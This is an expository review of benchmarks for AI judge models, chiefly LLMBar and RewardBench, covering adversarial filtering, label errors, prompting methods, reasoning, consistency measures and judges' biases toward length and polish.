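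Other researchers had people write new examples to fool a model, rather than filtering existing ones. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators tried to find sentence pairs that a model would misclassify but another person would get right. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a public platform for this kind of work. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if people will rely on a system in critical settings.

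Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, reply that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They worry mainly that a new model can top the ranking by making different errors rather than fewer. For example, if two models each fail a different 10% of the candidates, a benchmark made only of the first model's failures gives the first model 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Filtering can also remove every example of a skill that the first model has mastered, so a new model without that skill isn't penalized for lacking it.

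Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, goes further and calls absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of ability. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test consisting of its mistakes. Where the gold label is a majority vote on a matter of judgment, a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would also score zero on a test built from those disagreements. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowdworkers produced a verified error, so a test set built from the successful attempts leaves out more than nine in ten.

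Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these objections in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only the evaluation data, ran it with each of 18 models on four datasets, and scored all 18 models on every filtered set. Filtering with stronger models made the sets harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

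The rankings depended on which model did the filtering. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when tested on a set filtered with the same pretrained model. Stronger filters also left a larger share of examples on which the human annotators had disagreed.

Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few answers are enough to reorder them, so any very hard test is likely to change the rankings somewhat. They add that examples people disagree about can be valuable if the scoring allows for more than one answer. They don't reject adversarial filtering, but they advise against using the filter model itself to measure how hard the resulting set is.

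Li's 2026 results support the milder reading for most models, but not for those related to the models used to filter the questions. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice knowledge test built by removing questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, then reviewing the rest. Li compared how 75 systems ranked on the retained questions and on the full original set. The order changed for 261 of 2,775 pairs of systems, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions (guessing gives 25%), only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

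Four of the eight votes in the filter came from Meta's Llama-2 models. When Li added systems derived from the filter models, 36 reversals were statistically reliable, and in every one the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2. The later review may have contributed to this, since the released data don't separate its effect from the filter's. This is a reason for caution about any LLMBar ranking that includes ChatGPT. GPT-4 comes from the same developer and may also be penalized, though less than ChatGPT, but it still ranks above the other judges.

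Selecting questions with more than one model can reduce the damage. For a new round of data collection, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures as the target, so that the examples wouldn't fit one model's weaknesses too closely. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, keeps only questions that five open-weight models all fail, and uses them to test proprietary models that weren't used in the selection. This works to the extent that the proprietary models don't share the open ones' errors. Neither method addresses bad labels, and requiring five models to fail could make that problem worse.

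### How a filter collects label errors

If the gold label marks the worse answer as better, a judge that chooses the better answer counts as wrong, and the filter keeps the case as a hard one.

Selection can greatly increase the share of backwards labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have backwards labels, and each of the judge's independent votes has an 80% chance of picking the truly better answer. About 6% of the 950 correctly labelled candidates survive, or 53 cases. For the other 50, the judge's votes match the false label only 20% of the time, so 99% survive, or 49 cases. Selection has therefore raised the share of backwards labels from 5% to 48%. A more accurate judge raises it further, to more than 90% if each vote is right 90% of the time.

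Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but the share rises to 28% among photographs that one standard classifier misses and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment miss. The percentages don't carry over to LLMBar, which uses chatbot answers rather than images, but selecting cases that models miss raises the share of wrong labels there too.

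Checking by hand after the filter sometimes undoes this. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong and that people then screened for clear, single objects. Guo estimates from one annotator's blind labels that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard was also cleaned, by removing 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of its images from ImageNet still have no correct label.

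*RankJudge* (2026), a judge benchmark made of synthetic conversations, discards its hardest pairs. Labelling a random sample of 120 pairs by hand revealed few bad labels overall, but the bad and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the hardest pairs. The drawback is that these pairs are also the most useful for telling strong judges apart.

Zeng and colleagues filtered for hard cases, then examined every one they kept. This was the right order, because filtering concentrates any errors that an earlier check would have missed. But a reviewer who knows how a case was made may accept its label too readily. When Land and Bikel inspected suspicious items across many benchmarks, the most common problem was a label that followed the construction rule even though the other answer served the user better, as in the LLMBar case about 3D prints coming loose. A program that counts words, like the one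 used for the cousin prompts, can check an answer without any information about how it was produced.

### Two researchers and 80 cases

To test their labels, Zeng and colleagues drew 80 cases at random and had two of the paper's authors choose, for each case, the answer that better followed the instruction. Nobody who had curated the data took part, because the curators already knew the gold labels. The annotators agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial cases (95%) and 18 of the 20 natural ones (90%), or 94% overall.

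This is a good result, given that filtered examples had lower agreement than unfiltered ones in the experiments of Phang and colleagues. In LLMBar, agreement was at least as high on the filtered cases as on the natural ones, which suggests that the manual step removed most of the ambiguous candidates. The difference between 95% and 90% is only a few cases and doesn't mean much by itself.

Agreement shows that two informed people, working separately, usually read the cases in the same way. It doesn't show that they are right. Suppose that each annotator picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. Their expected rate of agreement is

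$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Setting this to 0.94 gives $a \approx 0.97$ or $a \approx 0.03$. The second solution is implausible for the whole set, but on any single case two annotators can agree and both be wrong. The 94% measures how often the annotators matched each other, not how often they matched the gold label.

The annotators' independence is also doubtful. They co-wrote a paper about answers that look good but ignore the instruction, so they knew to expect such answers. They probably also shared a view of how literally to take a request. Someone who wanted a nickname and got a question back might have judged that case differently. A more demanding check would use outsiders who don't know how the cases were made, let them answer "neither", and compare their choices with the gold labels.

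## How well do judge models detect the mismatched answers?

In 2023, GPT-4 rejected most of LLMBar's mismatched answers, while ChatGPT and several reward models preferred them. Zeng and colleagues told each prompted judge to pick the better answer for the instruction without explaining its choice. The table gives the percent accuracy of judges with this plain prompt and of two reward models from AlpacaFarm.

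| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward model, labels from people | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
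| Reward model, labels from models | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

The adversarial average gives the four subsets equal weight, although Neighbor has almost three times as many cases as GPTOut or Manual. Across all cases in the two subsets with altered instructions, Neighbor and GPTInst, GPT-4 got about 69% right and ChatGPT about 23%.

The filter lowered ChatGPT's score, but it did not use the reward models, and one of them still preferred the mismatched answer in more than four out of five Neighbor cases. However, that model may share some of the errors that the filter selects for, because it was trained on the verdicts of AlpacaFarm's prompted judges, and the four judges in the filter also came from AlpacaFarm. The reward model trained on people's choices did better on Neighbor, but its score of 38.1% was still well below chance.

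### What a better prompt can do

Zeng and colleagues then tried several ways of prompting the same models. These are the results for GPT-4, again in percent:

| Prompt | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Rules, explanation first | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
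| Rules, both orders reconciled | 77.6 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 96.0 |
| Rules, debate | 82.5 | 88.0 | 68.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| Rules, own criteria | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Rules, own reference answer | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Rules, own criteria and reference | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 88.2 |

Most of the improvement came from three written rules, which raised GPT-4's adversarial average by 7.7 points. The judge should first consider whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It should also mark down an answer that contains more or less than the user asked for, and ignore the order of the answers.

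The rules closely match how the researchers chose the gold labels. Without them, a judge has no definition of "better", and one that picks the explanation of the cube formula over a bare "96" may simply be favoring explanations. Some of GPT-4's errors with the plain prompt therefore probably came from applying a different standard rather than from missing the mismatch. This can't fully explain ChatGPT's errors, because its score fell slightly, from 32.0% to 30.6%, when it was given the same rules.

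The researchers had the judge write its own criteria by showing it only the instruction and asking for up to three questions about what a good answer would need. For a request for three tips on staying healthy, GPT-4's first question was whether the answer gives exactly three tips. The judge then used its questions when comparing the answers. This helped most on Neighbor, where the questions direct the judge's attention back to what the user asked.

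In the reference-answer method, the judge first answered the instruction itself, then used its own answer to help compare the two candidates. A judge that has worked out that the surface area is 96 should find it easier to accept the answer "96". But this only helps if the judge can produce a good answer. ChatGPT gained about one point from its own references. Prometheus, a small open model trained to rate answers, rose from 47.7% to 59.7% when it received references written by GPT-4.

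With both the criteria and the reference, GPT-4 reached 82.8% accuracy, the best result in the study but only two points higher than with the rules alone. The gain was larger on the cases with altered instructions, where its accuracy rose from about 69% to 87%. On GPTOut, its accuracy fell by 4.3 points, which is only about two of the 47 cases.

Asking judges to reconcile their verdicts from the two orders made them more consistent but not much more accurate. The judge explained its verdict in each order and, if the verdicts conflicted, read both arguments and decided again. ChatGPT's positional agreement rose from 61% with the rules alone to 80%, but its accuracy rose only from 30.6% to 33.3%, so it mostly became more consistent in its wrong answers. A debate among several copies of GPT-4 playing different roles lowered both accuracy and agreement.

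Surprisingly, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's score, from 80.8% with the rules alone to 76.6% when it also had to give a brief explanation before its verdict. Zeng and colleagues report that the explanations often favoured the answer with better surface quality even more strongly. PaLM 2 lost ten points, and its positional agreement fell from 72% to 40%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained two or three points, but their verdicts also became less stable, which is enough by itself to raise a score that starts below 50%.

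Showing the two answers side by side doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When GPT-4 instead rated each answer separately from 0 to 9, it scored 74.0% with the plain prompt and 82.4% with the best one, almost the same as before.

### Negations, sums and word counts

The smaller sets that Zeng and colleagues built outside the 419 cases show more directly whether a judge takes the instruction into account. The Normal and Negation sets use the same answer pairs with opposite gold labels, so if a judge ignores the request for an unhelpful answer, its two scores will add up to 100%. With the rules in its prompt, LLaMA-2 scored 99.2% on Normal and 5.9% on Negation, so it nearly always picked the helpful answer, even when the request was for an unhelpful one. GPT-4 scored 100% on Normal and 97.5% on Negation.

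GPT-4 did much worse on the sums. With the rules, it scored 63.9% when the instruction called for base 10 and 21.3% when it called for base 9, so it chose the base 10 working more often when that was wrong (79%) than when it was right (64%). ChatGPT scored 50% on both sets with a positional agreement of zero, which means it changed its verdict every time the answers swapped places.

GPT-4's score rose to 93.5% on base 9 and 94.4% on base 10 when it used its own criteria and reference answer. It isn't clear why, because the researchers had chosen sums that GPT-4 got wrong unless it first saw many worked examples, so its reference answers should often have been wrong too. Perhaps most of the gain came from the criteria, which could have led it to check the base, but the results don't separate their effect from that of the reference answers.

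No prompt helped much with the Constraint set, where the right answer is weak but obeys a rule such as "exactly 23 words". GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the rules and 55.6% with the best combination, and the other judges stayed below 50%.

### Why other benchmarks made the judges look alike

Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 on three other judge benchmarks, FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench, using both the plain prompt and the best combination. The judges scored about the same on these benchmarks, and the better prompt made little difference. On LLMBar's adversarial cases, scores differed clearly between models and between prompts. The researchers conclude that LLMBar is a better test for choosing a judge.

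One likely reason is noise in the older labels. FairEval's human annotators, for instance, had an average accuracy of only 71.7%. Suppose that a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and that a share $q$ of the gold labels is backwards, independently of the judge's errors. The judge's measured accuracy is then

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a$$

Noise therefore multiplies the accuracy gap between any two judges by $1-2q$. If a fifth of the labels are backwards, judges with true accuracies of 70% and 90% will score 62% and 74%. The samples from LLMEval² and MT-Bench also contain only 200 cases each, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

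But part of the wide spread between judges on LLMBar comes from the filter, which pushed ChatGPT further below GPT-4. The unfiltered Natural set is a fairer comparison. GPT-4 still leads ChatGPT by 14.5 points there, but ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 are within five points of each other. Clean labels seem enough to show that GPT-4 was the better judge. The wide gap between PaLM 2 and the two weakest judges appears only on the adversarial cases.

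### LLMBar inside RewardBench

Many later scores for LLMBar cases appear under the name Chat Hard, a section of RewardBench that takes 419 of its 456 cases from LLMBar. Lambert and colleagues took the other 37 from MT-Bench, using pairs in which one answer was rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6.

Chat Hard counts every case equally, unlike LLMBar's adversarial average. Almost exactly half of its cases involve mismatched answers. It also includes the easier Natural and MT-Bench cases, so a Chat Hard score of 80% is less impressive than an adversarial average of 80%.

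Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models, and many showed the same pattern as in 2023. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, scored 92% on the MT-Bench pairs and 91% on Natural, but 31% on Neighbor. The leading model, ArmoRM, has only 8 billion parameters but scored 67.9% on Neighbor, 77.2% on GPTInst and 76.8% on Chat Hard as a whole.

Some chat models beat ArmoRM on Neighbor without being good judges in general. Developers had trained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. Such a model can still serve as a reward model. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before the training, the score is

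$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. (The full formula has another term that depends only on the instruction, so it cancels out when two answers are compared.) An answer scores highly if training made it more likely.

Scored this way, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat reached 83.6% on Neighbor but only 57.3% on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section, where the better answer usually comes from the stronger model. Since the right answers in Neighbor are usually the plainer ones, a judge with no preference for polished answers, or a slight bias against them, could produce both results without paying much attention to the instruction. The model's 62.0% on GPTInst, where the answers differ less in polish, fits this explanation. A high Neighbor score is convincing only if the judge also does well where the polished answer is right.

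*RevisEval* (2024) reports that, among prompted judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.2% on Chat Hard and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 60.1%. The paper also creates reference answers by revising the answer under judgment, so that the reference stays close to what the judge has to assess. With these references, GPT-4o's score rose to 83.6%, a gain of 20 cases.

### Does reasoning still make judges worse?

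The 2023 result on step-by-step reasoning does not hold for newer models trained to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. It tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can answer either directly or after a long stretch of written "thinking", so each model's judgments can be compared with and without thinking. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

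| Method | Chat Hard accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Computation, relative to direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Three attempts combined | 61.7% | 3.0 |
| Written rubric | 68.9% | 1.3 |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.3% | 1.5 |
| Thinking | 78.8% | 1.9 |

Thinking helped the judge more than any other method, and Chat Hard was one of the parts of RewardBench where it helped most. On a sample of Chat Hard cases, thinking also raised how often the judge chose the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped, from 73% to 80%.

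Even if the thinking model got all 137 of the Chat Hard cases from Natural and MT-Bench right, it must have got at least about 70% of the 319 adversarial cases right to reach its total. GPT-4's score with the plain prompt in 2023, counted in the same way, was 71%, so a model small enough to run on a laptop roughly matched it two years later.

Model size still matters, though. Thinking raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 46.6% to 60.1%, but it raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model only from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

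The old and new results don't really contradict each other, because the methods differ. Zeng and colleagues asked models with no special training in reasoning for a brief explanation. Such a model can use the explanation to justify the answer that looked better at first. A model trained to reason has more room to restate the request, check each answer against it and change its mind. This account is plausible, but the Qwen3 experiments measured the verdicts and didn't test why they improved.

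### Consistency as a substitute for gold labels

How often a judge contradicts itself on other questions partly predicts its accuracy on LLMBar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that needs no gold labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and may declare a tie.

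Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first and $j$ second, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge reverses the sign when the answers swap places, so $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. Six answers make 15 pairs, and the inconsistency score for a question is the share of pairs that break this rule:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{I}(y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji})$$

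The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is essentially 1 minus positional agreement. A second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to put all six answers into a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever the true ranking is.

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen models and compared these measures with the models' error rates on LLMBar's adversarial cases. The rank correlation was 0.80 for the inconsistency score and 0.79 for the second measure, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge. It contradicted itself on 7% of the pairs in SAGE's easier version, compared with 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and 28% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

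Consistency is a useful shortcut for roughly ranking judges, but it can't replace labelled cases. With only thirteen models, its true correlation with accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The models also range from very small ones to some of the strongest of 2025. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so a high correlation doesn't show that consistency can separate two good judges. In a clear counterexample from the 2023 results, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 with the plain prompt had almost the same positional agreement on the adversarial cases (75.3% and 75.5%), but their accuracy was 32.6% and 60.7%.

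SAGE also supports some of the earlier findings about prompts, but for consistency rather than accuracy. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to all the pairs, its inconsistency fell by 16%. Debate between copies of a small Qwen3 model raised its inconsistency on the easier questions from 0.13 to 0.33. Debate made a larger Qwen3 model less consistent on the easier questions but more consistent on the harder ones. More reasoning effort made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b more consistent, in line with the results on Chat Hard.

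### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Open judges have improved on LLMBar without any training on altered instructions. In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 100,000 judged answer pairs, then on five batches of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

Their method estimates from the model's internal activity whether a verdict is likely to be right. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers inside the network just before it gives its verdict on case $x$. For each possible verdict $c$, such as "the first answer is better", the researchers take cases with known labels and calculate

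$$v_c = \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ when } c \text{ was right} \; - \; \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ when } c \text{ was wrong}$$

If the vector for a new case points in a similar direction to $v_c$, the verdict is probably reliable. Each round of training corrects the judge's wrong verdicts more strongly when they look unreliable by this measure. It also reuses older cases where the estimated reliability and the outcome disagreed most, such as wrong verdicts that had looked reliable.

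On LLMBar's adversarial subsets, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 64.95%, compared with 59.63% for the best ordinary training method that Xu and colleagues tried. For the larger judge, the scores were 70.18% and 57.05%. They don't isolate which part of their method produced these gains. The training also made the larger judge much worse on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where its score fell from 81% to 57%.

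Even the better of these two judges scores slightly below GPT-4's 73.1% from 2023 with a plain prompt, and well below GPT-4's 80.8% with the rules. Both judges give their verdict in a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step, so they cannot reason first. Given the Chat Hard results, this may be lowering their scores.

The closest comparison for leading commercial models is the Focus section of RewardBench 2, where the judge has to pick one good answer over three off-topic ones. Xu and colleagues list published scores of 86.2% for Claude Opus 4, 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73.4% for GPT-4.1. LMUnit, a specialised judge built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 97.0%.

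These numbers are not evidence that the same models would do as well on LLMBar. The larger VERA judge scored 89.8% on Focus, higher than all three commercial models. To get a Focus case right, a judge must prefer the good answer to each of three wrong ones. If they were as hard to reject as LLMBar's wrong answers, a judge that is right 70% of the time on single pairs could score at most 70% on Focus, and about 34% if its errors were independent. The off-topic answers in Focus must therefore be much easier to reject, at least for this judge.

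Judge models still had difficulty with exact demands in 2025, as GPT-4 had on the Constraint set. On RewardBench 2's section for precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, Claude Opus 4 41.9% and GPT-4.1 39.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Developers have since replaced all three with stronger models, so judges in late 2026 may score higher. But Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, also scored lower than people on IF-RewardBench.

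## Why do judges prefer the wrong answer?

A judge may choose a mismatched answer for three main reasons. It may give more weight to surface quality than to correctness, fail to keep track of exactly what the user asked, or be unable to work out which answer is correct.

The errors repeat when a judge is sampled again, so random slips don't explain them well. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled five verdicts per LLMBar case from the small Qwen3-1.7B model and took the majority. This raised accuracy only from 46.3% for a single verdict to 48.2%.

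The three explanations predict different results. Take a judge that prefers the "bigger fish to fry" answer when the user asked about smaller fish:

- If surface quality is the cause, the judge should choose correctly once both answers have the same length and style.
- If the judge loses track of the request, matching the styles won't help much. It should also have trouble saying which question an answer belongs to.
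- If the judge can't work out the correct answer, it should also fail when someone asks it to explain the phrase itself, and a good reference answer should help.

The causes can also combine, since a judge that can't tell which answer is correct may choose based on surface quality. But if that inability were the only cause, scores should be near 50%. A score far below that requires something that makes the judge prefer the wrong answer, such as the answer's length or the judge's confident misunderstanding of the question.

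### Six patterns in the errors

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, looked for causes by reading individual errors. They ran six judge models on LLMBar and other benchmarks, guessed what had attracted the judges to the wrong answers, and then found or wrote more cases with the same feature. If the judges consistently did worse on those cases too, the researchers accepted the guess. They ended up with six biases:

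- Length: a user wants a quick adventure story containing the words "sailors" and "boat". The right answer is short and uses both words. The wrong one is a long tale about a Captain Jack that uses neither.
- Concreteness: a user asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The right answer says that regular exercise can help. The wrong one cites a 2019 study and a figure of 200 minutes a week, and claims that exercise can even be a cure.
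- Empty reference: a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. The right answer asks for it, while the wrong one summarises a text that doesn't exist.
- Content continuation: suppose a user pastes the opening of a story and asks what its theme is. The wrong answer writes the next paragraph of the story.
- Nested instruction: a user asks for a paraphrase of the sentence "Write a creative poem about a turtle", and the wrong answer is a poem about a turtle. (This example comes from Moon, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Intention of Instruction*.)
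- Familiar knowledge: the wrong answer describes something better known than what the user asked about, as in the fish case.

Only length and concreteness are clearly surface qualities. With an empty reference, a continuation or a nested instruction, the wrong answer responds to something other than the request, so a judge that prefers it may have misidentified what the user wanted.

Even the length example involves more than length. Prometheus 2, an open judge model, chose the long story and wrote that both stories "include the required words, sailors and boat", which is false. Looking for two words is easy, so the judge probably could have done it. Either it never checked, or it preferred the longer story and wrote an explanation to fit.

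Park and colleagues also rejected some of their guesses. Judges had preferred "The area of the triangle is 30 square centimeters" to the correct "15cm²", perhaps because the wrong answer repeats words from the instruction. Other errors suggested that judges liked bullet points or a friendly tone. Further cases with these features didn't lower most judges' scores, so they dropped all three ideas. Testing such guesses matters because almost any feature of a wrong answer can look like the reason for an error after the fact.

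### EvalBiasBench

Park and colleagues then built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 cases covering the six biases. They edited or replaced cases until they all agreed that one answer in each was objectively right and the other showed the intended bias.

The researchers wanted to study the other five biases separately from length, so they first measured when length starts to matter. They grouped LLMBar's cases by how much longer the wrong answer was than the right one, then tested a judge they had trained on human preference data. Length began to affect the judge's accuracy when the wrong answer was more than twice as long. In the cases for the other five biases, they therefore kept each answer under twice the length of the other.

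This limit is rough because it comes from one judge, and the researchers compared different cases instead of lengthening the same answer step by step. LLMBar's longest wrong answers may also be its most polished.

The table shows accuracy in percent for four prompted judges and two reward models, averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Bias | Cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | FsfairX reward model | Starling-RM-34B |
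|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 91.2 | 61.8 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 11.8 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 60.7 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 57.1 |
| Empty reference | 13 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 30.8 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 84.6 |
| Content continuation | 12 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 91.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 20.8 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 45.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
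| All | 80 | 86.9 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 71.3 | 53.8 |

Inability can't explain why Llama 2 chose the wrong answer in all 17 length cases, whichever order the answers came in. Selection may explain some of the low scores, because Park and colleagues drew many cases from the errors of judges that included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but Llama 2 wasn't one of those judges.

No single cause explains all the results in the table. GPT-4o handled length well but got only half of the empty-reference verdicts right, while Starling showed the opposite pattern. Content continuation misled few of these judges. The categories are small, though, so one case changes a score by six to eight points.

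### Matching one answer to four instructions

Moon and colleagues tested whether models can match a response to its instruction when there is no second response to distract them. In their benchmark, IoInst, a model sees one response and four instructions and has to choose the instruction that the response answers. Of the 631 responses, 352 come from LLMBar.

This isolates the matching because there is only one response, so its polish can't favour any of the four options. The model has to understand that response but doesn't have to write its own.

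There are three versions of the test, which differ in the wrong instructions:

| Wrong instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 95.3% | 79.0% |
| The three most similar in a large pool | 92.3% | 70.1% |
| The same task with different detailed demands | 48.7% | 28.7% |

Guessing among the four would give 25% accuracy. In some of the errors, the models carried out one of the listed instructions instead of choosing one, much as they did in the nested-instruction errors. With similar instructions, GPT-3.5 made a valid choice 84% of the time, and 84% of those choices were correct.

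ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 models, had rejected only about 23% of LLMBar's mismatched answers. These models seem to have often been able to match an answer to its request, but failed to do so when a more attractive answer was available, which supports the surface-quality explanation. But the comparison is loose, because LLMBar's filter selected cases that ChatGPT got wrong, and the wrong instructions in IoInst may be less similar to the right ones. GPT-4o's scores may also be slightly too high, since the researchers reviewed its errors and replaced wrong instructions that fit the response.

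The detailed demands were much harder. For example, all four instructions might ask for a poem, but only one sets a word limit that the response meets. GPT-4o nearly always chose one of the four and was right about half the time. Its errors could come from poor counting or from not checking the demands, but surface quality can't explain them. GPT-4 had similar difficulty with LLMBar's Constraint set.

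### When each answer is right for a different request

A judge can also fail to account for the style a prompt requests. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used language models to write four answers to the same question in different styles, then to write a prompt for each answer that makes it the best of the four. In a set of answers defining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

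As with LLMBar's Normal and Negation sets, a reward model that favored the same kind of answer regardless of the instruction would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested got 70% of the pairs right, and the highest accuracy in picking the right answer out of all four was 49%.

So the scores do change with the request, but not reliably. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a 20% sample, so an answer may suit more than one prompt.

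*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) provides weaker evidence of the same problem. Deleting the question but keeping the worked solution generally changed reward scores less than deleting parts of the solution. But a worked solution often reveals what the question was, and even a small change in score can reverse a close comparison.

### Adding polish to the worse answer

The most direct way to test whether surface quality sways judges is to change an answer's style but not its content. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, which starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. In the concreteness test, for example, a language model adds specific-sounding details to the worse answer and removes such details from the better one. A stronger model then checks that the better answer is still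 better.

For some biases, the researchers leave the answers unchanged but, for instance, swap their order or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer the worse one. In total, 4,504 cases cover 12 biases.

The main score is the bias sensitivity rate, which counts only cases that the judge got right before the change:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

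This excludes the pairs that the judge couldn't get right in the first place. The table gives the rate in percent for five of the 18 judges. Position doesn't apply to Skywork, which is a reward model.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Concreteness | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
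| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.8 | – | 11.4 |

When the lengths changed, GPT-3.5 stopped choosing the better answer in 66% of the pairs where it had first identified it. This is strong evidence that surface quality is a cause. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length, position and formatting are the most persistent problems across judges. Park and colleagues had dropped formatting as a bias, but they looked only at bullet points and tested far fewer cases.

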